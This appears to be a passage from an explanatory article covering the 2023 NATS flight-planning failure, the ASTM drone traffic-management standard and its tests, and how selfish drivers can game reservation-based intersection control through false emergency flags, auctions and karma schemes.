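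At 8:32 a.m., the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The airline had filed it correctly, and Eurocontrol, the body that coordinates European air traffic, had added extra waypoints as usual. The program found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, then looked for the point where it would leave. It discarded two candidates because they weren't in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan also contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program treated the two as the same waypoint, which put the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

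Since this made no sense, the program disconnected itself to keep bad data away from the controllers. The backup system took over, received the same plan and did the same thing, so both were down within about 20 seconds. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. It protected NATS against a broken machine but not against a mistake in the program. Any group of AI agents that run on one model has the same weakness.

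Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with around 800 for the program in a busy period. They used most of this capacity to update flights already in the air, because controllers need accurate data on them. NATS and Eurocontrol limited departures to keep other aircraft out. From 11:00 they allowed 360 flights an hour into UK airspace, then 60, and from 13:00 only 30. The limits applied only to aircraft still on the ground in Europe and neighbouring regions. NATS could refuse new flights but had to make room for those already on the way, as the manager of a crossing must do for vehicles after a crash.

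The repair took hours because the bad plan was still at the front of the queue. The queue released a plan only once the program had finished processing it, so every time engineers reconnected the program, it received the same plan and shut down again. Resending a message until it gets an answer is sensible when a Request at a crossing is lost, but not when the message shuts down the program that receives it, and nothing in the system limited the number of attempts.

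The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not ask the software's manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for help until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

The CAA review found no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure. But the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled and 95,000 who waited over three hours. The panel put the total cost at between £75 million and £100 million. Several passengers had packed their medicine in suitcases they could no longer reach. One disabled woman, stuck in Portugal without a wheelchair or a suitable seat, had not fully recovered several months later.

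### Did everything have to stop?

NATS argued that shutting down was the safest choice because the program couldn't determine whether one flight plan was faulty or many, and carrying on might have sent controllers bad data. Frequentis Comsoft added that the system must not lose any message, because later messages amend earlier ones. The panel wasn't persuaded and thought the system should have set the bad plan aside and continued with the others.

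Tests by NATS in June 2024 strongly support the panel. They showed that the original 2018 version of the software would have detected that the result was nonsense, sent that one plan to a person and kept working. The manufacturer dropped this check when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS hadn't known that the check existed. So rejecting the bad data didn't have to mean closing most of the airspace.

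NATS estimated that matching 80% of the program's capacity by hand would take about 200 extra people, at £10.75 million a year, and it expected them to make more errors. The panel agreed with NATS that hiring them wasn't worthwhile, but it was more critical of how the CAA chose which systems to inspect. The CAA had not audited the 2021 changes because it thought they were unlikely to create significant safety risks. It was right about that, but a regulator that considers only safety will pay little attention to a system that can fail safely and still strand several hundred thousand people. The panel recommended that the CAA also consider how much airspace capacity a failure would remove.

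In June 2026 the CAA closed the last two of the review's 34 recommendations, including one on keeping as much airspace open as possible during a failure (CAA, 2026). On 8 September another NATS system failed. According to a preliminary report by NATS (2026), an old software defect had corrupted flight data, and a built-in measure for containing serious errors automatically disconnected the control centre for high-altitude flights over England and Wales from the main flight data system. Controllers could still see aircraft on radar and talk to pilots, but had to hand flights over to neighbouring centres manually, so NATS restricted traffic again. The failure delayed, cancelled or diverted more than 2,000 flights. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that it cost the UK economy £33m (Muncaster, 2026).

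NATS says the failure was unrelated to the one in 2023. This time the restrictions also caused congestion at the airports, because aircraft kept landing while few could take off, and some flights already in the air had to divert. Dresner and Stone foresaw a similar problem if every car stopped inside the crossing.

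## How do drone operators reserve airspace without one central manager?

When NATS's flight planning program stopped in 2023, airlines had nowhere else to send their flight plans. Low-altitude drone traffic doesn't have to depend on a single manager. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules for drones below 400 feet (about 120 metres) but leaves daily coordination to the operators and to competing companies called UAS service suppliers. (A UAS, or unmanned aircraft system, is a drone plus the equipment that controls it.) Each supplier files its customers' flight plans, checks them against other suppliers' plans, and warns customers when something changes.

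This works only if all suppliers exchange plans in the same way. *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), from the standards body ASTM International, sets rules for this exchange that are meant for use in any country. The rules divide the job that one program does at a crossing among several parties. The regulator decides which flights have priority, a shared discovery service keeps an index of plans, and each supplier checks its own customers' plans, which gives it a commercial interest in approving them.

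### What an operator files

In an operational intent, the start time of each block of airspace is the earliest moment the drone might enter it, and the end time is the latest moment it might leave. An operator surveying a field might book one block for the whole flight. A delivery operator books a chain of overlapping blocks along the drone's route and needs each one only briefly.

The size of a block depends on how well the drone keeps to its course. The supplier or operator adds up the likely errors in defining the path, steering along it and measuring the drone's position, then allows for wind and a late departure. An operator who buys a more precise drone can book smaller blocks and fly closer to other drones.

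At Dresner and Stone's crossing, the manager works out what space each car needs. Under the ASTM standard, only the supplier that creates the blocks has to understand the drone, and the other suppliers see only the blocks. They don't have to keep up with every model of drone, but they also can't tell whether a block is larger than it needs to be. ASTM wants blocks to be as small as the safety target allows, because larger ones keep other drones out. The standard sets no rules on fair access to airspace, and for now only requires suppliers to log information that could help in writing them.

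### A filing that meets a conflict

Suppose a pharmacy wants to fly medicine by drone along a river at a height of 60 metres, passing a bridge between 14:04 and 14:06. An engineering firm has already booked the air around the bridge, from the ground up to 80 metres, from 14:00 to 14:20 for an inspection.

The pharmacy's supplier first asks the discovery service what else is planned along the river at that time. The service stores only roughly where and when each plan takes place and how to contact the supplier responsible for it. Because its map is coarse, it never misses a real overlap but sometimes returns plans that are merely nearby. In this case it returns the inspection.

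The pharmacy's supplier then contacts the engineering firm's supplier directly and receives the exact blocks, the flight's priority and the plan's current version number, which changes whenever the plan does. Two plans conflict if any of their blocks share even one point in space at overlapping times, as these two plans do.

The regulator's rules determine which flight has to change its plan. A lower-priority flight must plan around a higher-priority one. The regulator may allow flights of equal priority to overlap, for example among hobbyists who can see one another's drones. If it doesn't, the flight planned first keeps its planned route and time. The pharmacy planned second, so its supplier has to find another route or time. ASTM deliberately doesn't specify how to do this, so that suppliers can compete on doing it well. In NASA's version, operators can sometimes negotiate to share the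 overlapping space without replanning, according to *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4*.

Here the supplier decides to send the drone over the inspection, in a block between 90 and 110 metres. It files the new plan with the discovery service and attaches the version numbers of all the relevant plans it has looked at. The service compares these with its own index and refuses the filing if any version number is missing or out of date.

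Suppose that while the pharmacy's supplier was working out its detour, the police booked the air above the bridge through a third supplier. The pharmacy's list doesn't include the police flight, so the filing fails, and the reply names the missing plan. The supplier fetches that plan, sees that the detour is blocked too, and delays the departure by 17 minutes. This time the list is complete, and the discovery service accepts its flight plan. The supplier then sends the details to the other suppliers subscribed to that area, and keeps its own subscription so that they will tell it about later changes.

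Database engineers call this method optimistic concurrency control. Suppliers don't lock the airspace while planning, so two can work on the same stretch of river at once, but the one that files second has to check the airspace again. Several synchronised copies of the discovery service keep the index available, and a supplier can switch to another copy if one fails.

The version numbers show that a supplier has up-to-date information about the other plans, but not that its own plan avoids them. The discovery service can't check this because it doesn't have the exact blocks. A supplier that saw the inspection and filed a plan straight through it would still pass if it submitted a complete list. An intersection manager, by contrast, checks every tile itself before granting a reservation.

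An accepted plan is also less secure than a car's reservation. If an air ambulance with higher priority later files a plan across the river, the pharmacy's supplier has to replan, and it can't start the flight while a forbidden conflict remains. Authorities can also publish constraints, which close blocks of airspace or attach warnings to them. Suppliers only have to pass these on to the operator, who is responsible for obeying them.

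### From filing to landing

After filing, the plan is always in one of five states, and its supplier tells other suppliers whenever the state changes.

| State | What it means | What other suppliers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The supplier has checked the plan against the others and filed it | Those with an interest in the area receive the plan |
| Activated | The operator has announced the start of the flight | Those with an interest in the area receive the new state |
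| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its blocks, or the operator tried to start early, late or in the wrong place | Those with plans that overlap or are close by receive extra blocks showing where the drone may go, and can ask for its position |
| Contingent | The drone can't return to its plan | The same suppliers receive blocks that replace the original ones, and can ask for its position |
| Ended | The operator has finished with the airspace or won't use it | Those with an interest in the area learn only that the plan has gone |

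Suppose a gust blows the pharmacy's drone out of its blocks and towards a second inspection further down the river. The pharmacy's supplier changes the plan to nonconforming and adds a block that covers the drone's likely path back. The inspector's supplier gets a message, sees the overlap and asks for the pharmacy drone's position. If the drone gets back into its blocks, its supplier removes the extra one and the plan returns to activated. If a motor has failed, the plan becomes contingent, and the new blocks cover everywhere the drone might go, which in the worst case is as far as its battery could take it. A plan also becomes contingent automatically if the drone stays nonconforming for too long. Once a plan is contingent, it can't return to activated and can only end.

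The discovery service doesn't require the list of version numbers for nonconforming and contingent plans, because a supplier reporting a stray drone needs to describe where the drone is even if that conflicts with every plan nearby. Other suppliers must plan new flights around it. Operators whose existing flights are overlapped, such as the inspector, decide for themselves whether to land, reroute or carry on.

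Under the ASTM standard, a supplier marks a drone as nonconforming if its position reports stop for longer than a set time. This rule would cause false alarms for a drone inspecting the inside of a pipe, so regulators can approve other methods, such as having a person watch the drone. If a supplier's system goes down, its customers can't activate their plans, so their flights wait on the ground. Other suppliers' customers can keep flying.

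### What 95% conformance allows

No drone stays inside its blocks all the time, so the standard requires operators to make the blocks large enough to contain the drone for a minimum share of the flight, typically 95%. At 95%, a drone could spend up to one minute of a 20-minute flight outside its blocks.

If two neighbouring drones are each inside their blocks 95% of the time and stray independently, both are inside about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), and at least one is outside the other 10%. Both are outside at once 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and even then they may be far apart.

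Wind breaks this independence. If the same gusts pushed both drones out at the same moments, both would be inside more often than before, 95% of the time, but both would also be outside 5% of the time, 20 times as often as before. The danger depends on the drones. Two identical ones may drift together and keep their distance, while a light drone may be blown into a heavy one that has hardly moved.

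Someone also has to check the 95% figure. In addition to the monitoring of individual flights, ASTM describes a service that tracks each operator's record over time and notifies operators whose drones stray too often. The cause may be blocks that are too small, a drone that performs worse than its operator thinks, or careless procedures. Both kinds of monitoring rely largely on positions the drone itself reports, so a drone that falsely reports being in its block will appear to conform.

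### When advance planning isn't enough

In *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, NASA researchers Xue, Kuo and colleagues calculated how often drones can go badly off plan before advance coordination is no longer enough. They ignored brief drifts out of a block, assuming an extra margin covers them. They counted flights that go off-nominal, after which others can't use the rest of the filed plan until someone updates it.

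Let p be the probability that a flight goes off-nominal. If this happens at a random moment, about half the flight's blocks are still to come, so any given block is invalid with a probability of about p/2. Xue and colleagues then consider every pair among the m flights in an hour, and assume that coordination works only if every flight's plan is valid. This gives

probability that coordination works = (1 − p/2)^(m(m − 1))

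If the collision risk is zero when coordination works and 1 in 10,000 when it doesn't, coordination has to work 99.9% of the time to reach a target of 1 in 10 million. That allows about one flight in 45,000 to go off plan at 10 flights an hour, and about one in 5 million at 100 flights an hour. If drones go off plan more often than that, the system also needs a way to check live whether drones are following their plans and to move others out of the way.

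These limits are probably too strict. The formula treats the pairs as independent, so it counts each flight's chance of going off plan once for every other flight. Counting each flight once changes the exponent to m and relaxes the limits to about one flight in 5,000 and one in 50,000. The analysis also assumes that a single stray drone cancels the benefit of coordination for everyone that hour, even for flights on the other side of town. Correcting for this would relax the limits further, but busier airspace would still need more reliable drones.

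Xue and colleagues also considered people on the ground, who they think matter more than the drones. They assumed that a collision at 400 feet between two drones, each weighing two pounds, scatters dangerous fragments over at most 72 square metres. That would injure 72 people in a crowd with one person per square metre, but an average of 0.003 people in a rural area. They first set a limit of 1.5 injuries per 100,000 flight hours, which they equate to 766 injuries a year with 10,000 drones in the air for 14 hours a day. Under this limit, only flights over dense crowds would need live monitoring. Under a stricter limit, equivalent to ten injuries a year, even rural flights would need it if drones went off plan often enough.

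The analysis shows when monitoring becomes necessary but not whether it is enough, because it assumes that warnings arrive instantly and other drones get out of the way instantly. Dresner and Stone's experiments with a slow-reacting manager suggest that this assumption matters a lot.

### Density and drones that don't take part

*Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction*, a 2023 study by Evans, Egorov Nova and colleagues at Airbus and Johns Hopkins University, simulated the flights instead. In a simple scenario, drones flew out and back at random over an area 25 kilometres square. In a more realistic one, they flew over a part of Denver five kilometres square. Half of the Denver flights were deliveries from warehouses, a fifth were inspections along roads and railways, and the rest were a mix of other trips. Traffic ranged from 100 to 600 flights an hour. Drones that took part in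 coordination waited to depart until their blocks were free, and every drone had random errors in speed, heading and altitude.

When drones coordinated, collisions were too rare to count reliably, so the researchers counted how often two drones came within 42.5 metres of each other horizontally and estimated the number of collisions from that. In uncoordinated runs of the simple scenario, about 18% of these encounters ended in a collision, defined as the drones coming within three metres of each other.

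Coordination cut collisions by about 99% in both scenarios, however dense the traffic was. Collisions still rose with traffic. Keeping drones in their blocks 99% of the time instead of 95% made little difference.

Participation mattered much more. When only three quarters of flights coordinated, the benefit fell by an average of 25% in the simple scenario and 41% in Denver. Of every 100 collisions that would happen without coordination, about one remains if everyone takes part, but with three quarters taking part, about 26 remain in the simple scenario and 42 in Denver. The Denver result is close to what we would expect if a pair of drones is protected only when both file plans. If a quarter of drones don't file, both drones file in only 56% of pairs (0.75 × 0.75), which leaves 44% unprotected. It isn't clear why the simple scenario did better.

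The constant 99% seems to contradict Xue and colleagues' finding that coordination works less well as traffic grows, mostly because the two studies model different failures. Evans and colleagues' drones wobble around their planned paths but never abandon them, whereas Xue and colleagues' drones do, and each one that does affects all the others. Evans and colleagues also leave weather for future work. The 99% is therefore a fair estimate for working drones on a calm day, but we can infer little from it about a storm that blows a whole fleet off course.

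### Three layers of protection

Reservations are the first of three layers that keep aircraft apart. This planning layer uses the filed blocks to prevent conflicts, either before take-off or well before they would happen. The second layer is separation in flight, when somebody notices from the drones' current positions, speeds and headings that two are getting too close and changes a route. The third is collision avoidance, a last resort in which equipment on the drone makes it swerve or climb seconds before impact.

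The ASTM standard covers only planning and warnings about stray drones, and the warnings may help keep aircraft apart. It estimates that planning makes collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many drones take part and how often they go off plan. It doesn't cover drones that don't file plans, and it covers crewed aircraft only if someone has published a constraint around their flight.

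Dresner and Stone's cars go without the last layer, collision avoidance, inside the crossing so that they can pass very close to one another. Drones don't need to pass that closely, so they can keep collision avoidance on without it interfering with the reservations. Collision avoidance also protects them from a drone that never filed a plan, as long as their sensors can detect it.

### Testing the suppliers

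Between July 2022 and April 2023, the FAA, NASA and industry tested the system with real drones in New York, Virginia and Texas. They added simulated flights to make the airspace busier and scripted as few events as they could. Six suppliers took part, including Wing, which also flies deliveries. The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) concluded that the standard should support coordination and conformance monitoring among several suppliers, though this still needed evaluation in real-world operations.

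The test also found two gaps in how the standard was implemented. One was availability arbitration, the procedure for deciding that a supplier is down. If the engineering firm's supplier stops answering, the pharmacy's supplier can't get the exact blocks for the bridge inspection. Somebody has to declare that supplier down, and the other suppliers need to know how to handle its customers' plans. A competitor shouldn't declare it down alone, since the competitor might gain from the result.

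The other gap was the lack of long-term monitoring of how well each operator's drones keep to their blocks. Without monitoring, the 95% figure is only the operator's own estimate before take-off, and nobody finds out if the true figure is 80%.

The FAA also asked industry to settle governance questions, such as the quality of service that suppliers must provide. During the test, industry ran the authorization server, which issues the digital passes that suppliers need in order to exchange data. Even without one central manager, whoever runs this server controls who can join, much as the trusted authority does in Aiyer and colleagues' backup service.

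Before a supplier joins, it can run its software against an open-source test suite from InterUSS, a Linux Foundation project. One test files a plan, then tries to file an overlapping one without the first plan's version number. An InterUSS test report shows that the discovery service passes only if it refuses the second plan and lists the first in its reply. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*, a form for evaluating suppliers, requires suppliers that offer conflict detection and conformance monitoring to submit a report from an accepted test system.

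Passing these tests shows that a supplier's software followed the rules that day. A later rewrite may remove a safeguard, as it did at NATS. Authorities can also use the InterUSS suite to monitor suppliers continuously, according to *2024 uncrewed operations have arrived*, published by CANSO, a trade body for air traffic control organisations. That would catch a faulty update sooner. It would help less against a supplier that recognises test flights and follows the rules only for them.

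### The unfinished US rules

In the United States, operators who want to fly drones beyond their line of sight still need individual permission, such as a waiver. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace this with general rules for routine flights. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, argues that Part 108 could transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics. A companion rule, Part 146, would govern companies that provide services to drone operators, including how the FAA certifies them.

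Neither set of rules was in force in early December 2026. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025, nearly 11 months late, and by law had 16 months from then to issue the final rule. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the final Part 108 went to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs for review on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 8 December, the day after the deadline. The drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, called on the government to publish both sets of rules. Until it does, suppliers can't apply for permanent certification.

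Much of the dispute is about aircraft that don't take part in the system. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft using airports and heliports, the airspace around busier airports, and flights over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether it broadcasts or not. The FAA reopened public comments on the question in January 2026, and a later Government Accountability Office report found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

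The proposal would give pilots a strong reason to install a transmitter, and participation mattered most in Evans and colleagues' simulations. But a pilot without one would have to spot a small drone by eye in time to give way to it. Under AOPA's alternative, the drone would have to detect the aircraft, so it would need sensors good enough to find one that sends no signal.

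## Can a selfish driver or airline gain by lying?

Dresner and Stone's manager uses each car's stated arrival time and speed to estimate its distance from the crossing. They accept these figures because they see no incentive for cars to misstate them.

A car that simply wants to cross an intersection gains nothing by lying about its arrival time or position. If it claims it will arrive at five seconds past noon but arrives at eight seconds past, it can't use its reservation. Pretending to be closer than it is doesn't help either, because it still can't drive through the car in front. But a selfish car can gain from some other ways of exploiting the protocol.

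### Booking early and booking twice

Reservations are free to make and cancel, with no deposit. Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow lorry. If the lorry turns off, the car will reach the crossing at five seconds past noon, and otherwise at eight seconds past. An honest car books the later time and sends a Change-Request if the lorry turns off. A selfish car books the earlier time and cancels if the lorry stays in its way. This gamble benefits the selfish car when early times are scarcer than late ones, but it harms the cars that the manager refused in the meantime.

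A car can also gain without lying, by booking first. *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) gives an example in which six cars on a main road and two on a side road will reach a crossing at the same moment. The side road is long and empty, so its cars know their arrival time early and book 18 seconds ahead. The main-road cars must first pass through another crossing and can book only 12 seconds ahead. Under first-come, first-served (FCFS), the two side-road cars go first and the six main-road cars wait six seconds each, 36 in total. Coordinated traffic lights would have delayed the two side-road cars instead, for a total of 12 seconds.

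Holding several reservations at one crossing is harder. A car that has a reservation may only change or cancel it, and the manager can ignore any further Request from the same vehicle number, which works as long as the car can't invent a second number. But each crossing's manager keeps its own record, so a car that hasn't chosen its route could book two neighbouring crossings and use only one.

### Lying about when you want to cross

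In *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments*, Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2018) found that a car can gain by lying under a slightly different version of first-come, first-served (FCFS). Their intersection manager looks at two requests together and lets the car with the earlier desired time go first. Crossing earlier or later than desired means speeding up or braking, so each car tries to cross as close as possible to its desired time. The cars must cross exactly at the times the manager assigns, so neither can book a time it can't make.

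Suppose each car needs the crossing for 4 seconds. Car A wants to cross at 10 seconds past noon and car B at 11. If both are honest, A crosses at 10 and B at 14, three seconds late. If B instead claims to want 9.9, it crosses at that time, only 1.1 seconds early, and A waits until 13.9. A can then claim 9.8, and so on.

The undercutting stops when going first would put a car further from its desired time than going second. For example, if A claims 8.5 and B claims a moment later, A crosses at 8.5 and B at 12.5, each 1.5 seconds from the time it wanted. B could go first only by crossing more than 2.5 seconds early, so it keeps its claim. If discomfort grows with the square of the deviation, the cars' combined discomfort is 4.5, compared with 9 if both had been honest.

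But other stable outcomes favor A or B, and the cars may not settle on the same one. Sayin and colleagues therefore add a go-between that collects the cars' true times and makes claims to the manager on their behalf, aiming for the even split. They conclude that neither car then gains by misreporting. An even split alone doesn't ensure this, because B could say it wanted 10.5 and move both crossing times forward by a quarter of a second. The result therefore depends on how the go-between turns reports into claims. It also covers only two cars that value their time in the same way.

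### The emergency flag

An ordinary car in Dresner and Stone's system would probably gain the most from the simplest lie, setting the emergency flag in its Request. While an emergency vehicle is approaching, the manager grants reservations only to cars in the emergency vehicle's lane, including ordinary cars that would otherwise block it.

In the simulations, one vehicle in a thousand was an emergency vehicle. These vehicles had shorter delays than average at every level of traffic, and the advantage grew as traffic got heavier. A driver who falsely claims to be an emergency vehicle would therefore gain most at rush hour. The lie also helps everyone else in the same lane, so the drivers best placed to notice it have no reason to report it. If every lane contained one such car, the manager would grant requests from all of them and a real ambulance would get no priority.

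Dresner and Stone note that a real system would need safeguards, such as a secret key. In a challenge-response system, the manager sends the vehicle a random number, and only a vehicle with the right key can compute the correct answer. This stops an ordinary car from posing as an ambulance, but a real ambulance driver could still set the flag when there is no emergency. To catch that, someone would have to compare the crossing's records with the ambulance service's list of calls.

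### Selling the crossing

Drivers lie about emergencies partly because they have no honest way to say they are in a hurry. An auction lets them show it by bidding more. In *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks*, Vasirani and Ossowski (2012) keep Dresner and Stone's reservations but sell them to the cars that bid most.

Each car bids for the whole set of tiles and times on its path, because part of a path is useless. This makes the auction combinatorial, so the manager looks for the most valuable set of bids that don't conflict. Finding the best set can take too long, so the manager uses a method that can stop at any moment and return the best set it has found. Losing cars bid again in the next round. Cars may cancel reservations they have won, but the protocol includes constraints to stop them from cancelling strategically, according to Santos,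 Fernández and colleagues (2020), in *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies*.

In Vasirani and Ossowski's simulations, drivers who paid more waited less, but no payment could eliminate the delay because they could still get stuck behind someone who paid less. Average delay was higher than under first-come, first-served (FCFS), and the gap widened as traffic increased. The auction favours drivers who value a reservation most, which doesn't necessarily get the most cars across.

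With many crossings, prices can also spread traffic out. Each manager sets a minimum price for each approach road and updates it according to demand:

new price = old price × (1 + excess demand / supply)

If a crossing can comfortably serve 20 cars from a road whose minimum price is 10 cents, that price rises to 12.5 cents when 25 cars want to cross and falls to 7.5 cents when only 15 do. In a simulation of Madrid's main roads, this system gave shorter average journeys than FCFS. But the FCFS drivers chose the route that would be fastest on empty roads, regardless of congestion, so some of the improvement may come from giving drivers any information about congestion.

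### A second-price auction with three cars

In Vasirani and Ossowski's auction, winners pay what they bid, so a driver who expects weak competition has reason to bid less than the reservation is worth to him. Rey, Levin and Dixit (2020), in *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions*, therefore class the auction as not incentive-compatible, meaning that telling the truth is not always a bidder's best choice.

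The best-known example is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three cars are waiting, and avoiding one turn's wait is worth 8 cents to car A, 6 to B and 3 to C. If they all bid honestly, A wins and pays 6 cents, for a gain of 2. A would still pay 6 if it bid 7, and would lose if it bid 5. If B bids 9, it wins but pays 8 cents for something worth 6 to it.

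This reasoning assumes that the auction happens only once. At a real crossing, the losers have to bid again for the next turn. If B bids honestly, it loses the first auction and waits one turn, which costs it 6 cents, then beats C and pays 3, for a total of 9 cents. If it bids 9 at the start, it crosses immediately for 8. Overbidding saves B a cent but delays A, which loses most by waiting.

The manager can fix this by deciding the whole order in one auction and charging each car for the delay it causes others. A holds up B and C by one turn each, so it pays 6 + 3 = 9 cents. B holds up only C, so it pays 3 cents, and C pays nothing. B's wait costs it another 6 cents, so its total cost is again 9 cents. To go first, B would have to pay 8 + 3 = 11 cents, so it no longer gains by lying. Rey and colleagues describe a 2018 design by Sayin and others that charges for delay this way, using the values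 of time stated by every car within range.

But new cars keep arriving. Suppose car D pulls up in A's place after A leaves, and bids 7. D goes ahead of B, which waits a second turn, and B's total rises to 15 cents. B would have done better to claim 9 at the start and pay 11 cents. B gains on average from this lie if the chance of a car like D arriving is more than one in three.

Rey and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated a million drivers at a four-lane crossing. Under an auction that ignored future arrivals, some drivers could reduce their total costs by overstating the value of their time. (The paper's introduction says understating, but its results and the example above suggest overstating.) They solve this by charging each driver for the expected delay to cars that haven't arrived yet as well as to those already waiting. To calculate the charge, the manager has to know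 how often cars arrive and how drivers' values of time vary.

The amounts at stake are tiny. In one example, a driver who values time at $7 an hour expects to wait 1.25 seconds and pays 0.45 cents. Few people would bother to lie over that, but a car manufacturer would have to program the lie only once for all its cars.

### Paying for the car in front

Drivers behind the front row also want the queue to move. In *Auction-based autonomous intersection management*, Carlino, Boyles and Stone let them contribute to the bid of the car at the front of their lane. In their example, the front driver offers 30 cents and the driver behind adds 20. Their combined bid of 50 cents beats the runner-up's 40, so they split the 40 cents in proportion to their bids, paying 24 and 16. The second driver has then paid 16 cents to move up one place and must bid again to cross. If richer drivers have since joined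 the other lanes, the second driver may lose repeatedly.

Carlino and colleagues also worried that a driver with no money might wait forever. They added "system bids", in which the manager multiplies the bids of cars that have waited a long time, are leaving a full road or can cross alongside others. The manager treats a bid of nothing as one cent, so after a minute's wait it counts as 60 cents.

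The tests of these rules used simplified maps of four American cities, with 30,000 drivers who had budgets from $0 to $5. Some crossings used stop signs or traffic lights, and others used reservations. For comparison, another version counted every driver's bid equally and involved no money. The table shows average trip times in seconds.

| City | Order of request | Equal bids | Auction | Equal bids with system bids | Auction with system bids |
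|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 4,846 | 4,805 | 4,647 | 4,696 | 4,337 |
| Baton Rouge | 1,599 | 1,752 | 1,821 | 1,240 | 1,236 |
| Seattle | 4,713 | 2,926 | 2,666 | 3,599 | 3,488 |
| San Francisco | 1,883 | 1,878 | 1,596 | 1,593 | 1,573 |

Money contributed less than the auction's overall results suggest. In Seattle, the auction cut trips by 2,047 seconds, but equal bids alone cut them by 1,787. In Baton Rouge, the auction made trips longer until Carlino and colleagues added system bids, and even then it did no better than equal bids. In San Francisco, however, the auction helped and equal bids alone did not.

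Levin and Boyles, in *Intersection Auctions and Reservation-Based Control in Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, similarly found that much of the benefit of simple auctions over first-come, first-served came from their randomising effect, which gave longer queues a larger share of the crossing. A city could get that benefit without charging anyone.

### Wealth and karma

An incentive-compatible auction reveals what each driver is willing to pay, which depends on wealth as well as urgency. If car C in the example is taking someone poor to hospital and car A is taking someone rich to play golf, C's honest bid may be 3 cents and A's 8. The auction then works as designed, and C goes last. Rey and colleagues found that the lowest bidders' waits grew especially steeply in heavy traffic.

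One response is to give the money to the people who wait. In *Pay for intersection priority*, Lin and Jabari (2020) let cars trade time, so that those that go first compensate those that wait. Rey and colleagues note that tests suggest this scheme resists manipulation, but that no one has proved it incentive-compatible. Paying those who wait could also tempt drivers to exaggerate how much they mind waiting.

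Another response is to replace money with credits that drivers can't buy. In the karma system that Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019, a driver gives other drivers karma to go first and earns it by letting them go first. A nurse could give way on quiet mornings and use her karma when she is late for a shift. Dresner and Stone describe an earlier credit scheme by Balan and Luke, which used traffic lights to give short waits to drivers who had already waited a long time. Balan and Luke designed it for fairness, but it was also reasonably efficient.

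Karma removes the advantage of wealth but not the incentive to lie. Rey and colleagues list Censi's system as considering fairness but not as incentive-compatible. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (Kosay, Saltan and colleagues, 2025) adds that artificial currencies may have little value outside the system. A tourist on the last day of a holiday, for instance, has no reason to save karma and might as well spend it all at the first crossing. Karma also works poorly for people who are in a hurry every day, such as a parent with two jobs, because they rarely have a chance to earn any.

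### When honest drivers choose the wrong road

Selfish drivers can make a reservation system worse than traffic lights without lying. In Levin and colleagues' main example, 1,800 cars an hour drive to the same destination. At a fork, drivers choose between a main road, which takes 80 seconds, and a local road, which takes 60 seconds but can carry only 1,200 cars an hour. The two roads meet again at a junction. The stretches before the fork and after the junction take 30 seconds each.

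At first the junction has a traffic light that gives the main road 60 seconds of green and the local road 10. If cars arrive at random moments in the cycle, this adds an average of about 26 seconds to the local route and less than one to the main route. The local route therefore takes about 146 seconds and the main route about 141, so everyone takes the main road and traffic flows freely. (Levin and colleagues give about 170 seconds for the local route, apparently by mistake, but the main road is faster either way.)

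Then the city replaces the light with FCFS reservations. Cars from the local road no longer wait long at the junction, so their trip takes just over 120 seconds, compared with at least 140 by the main road. All 1,800 cars an hour now choose the local road, which can carry only 1,200, so a queue before the fork grows by 600 cars an hour. After two hours it is 1,200 cars long, and a new arrival waits an hour in it. When drivers reach the fork, both roads ahead are clear and the local one is still 20 seconds faster, so they take it.

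The junction manager can't detect the problem because traffic there is flowing well. To fix it, the manager would have to delay or charge cars from the local road even when nobody else wants to cross, which conflicts with the usual aim of never leaving a crossing idle.

Kosay and colleagues try to influence drivers' routes without charging them. Their system changes the timestamps on requests before the manager processes them, so that a car on an overused route counts as having asked later than it did. A central planner calculates the adjustments for each route in advance. In simulations of the Sioux Falls road network, this removed up to 71% of the gap between the total travel time when drivers choose routes selfishly and the lowest possible total.

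The planner has to know each car's route, which it can partly reconstruct from the car's requests at earlier crossings. Cars could also state where they are going next, but that would give them a new reason to lie. A later timestamp delays a car only if there is another car to let through first. In Levin and colleagues' example, no cars are left on the main road, so a later timestamp would do nothing unless the manager also made cars wait at an empty junction.

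How often such problems would occur depends on the street layout. Levin and colleagues simulated three parts of Austin with first-come, first-served reservations. Around the junction of two main roads, the average trip at full demand took 32.5 minutes with reservations and 26.4 with traffic lights. On a motorway with 70% of normal demand, reservations at the ramps increased the average trip from 5.4 minutes to 15.6. But in the downtown grid, with 546 crossings, they cut it from 15.5 minutes to 7.5. The downtown streets are mostly of similar size, and drivers can avoid a busy crossing by taking a parallel street.

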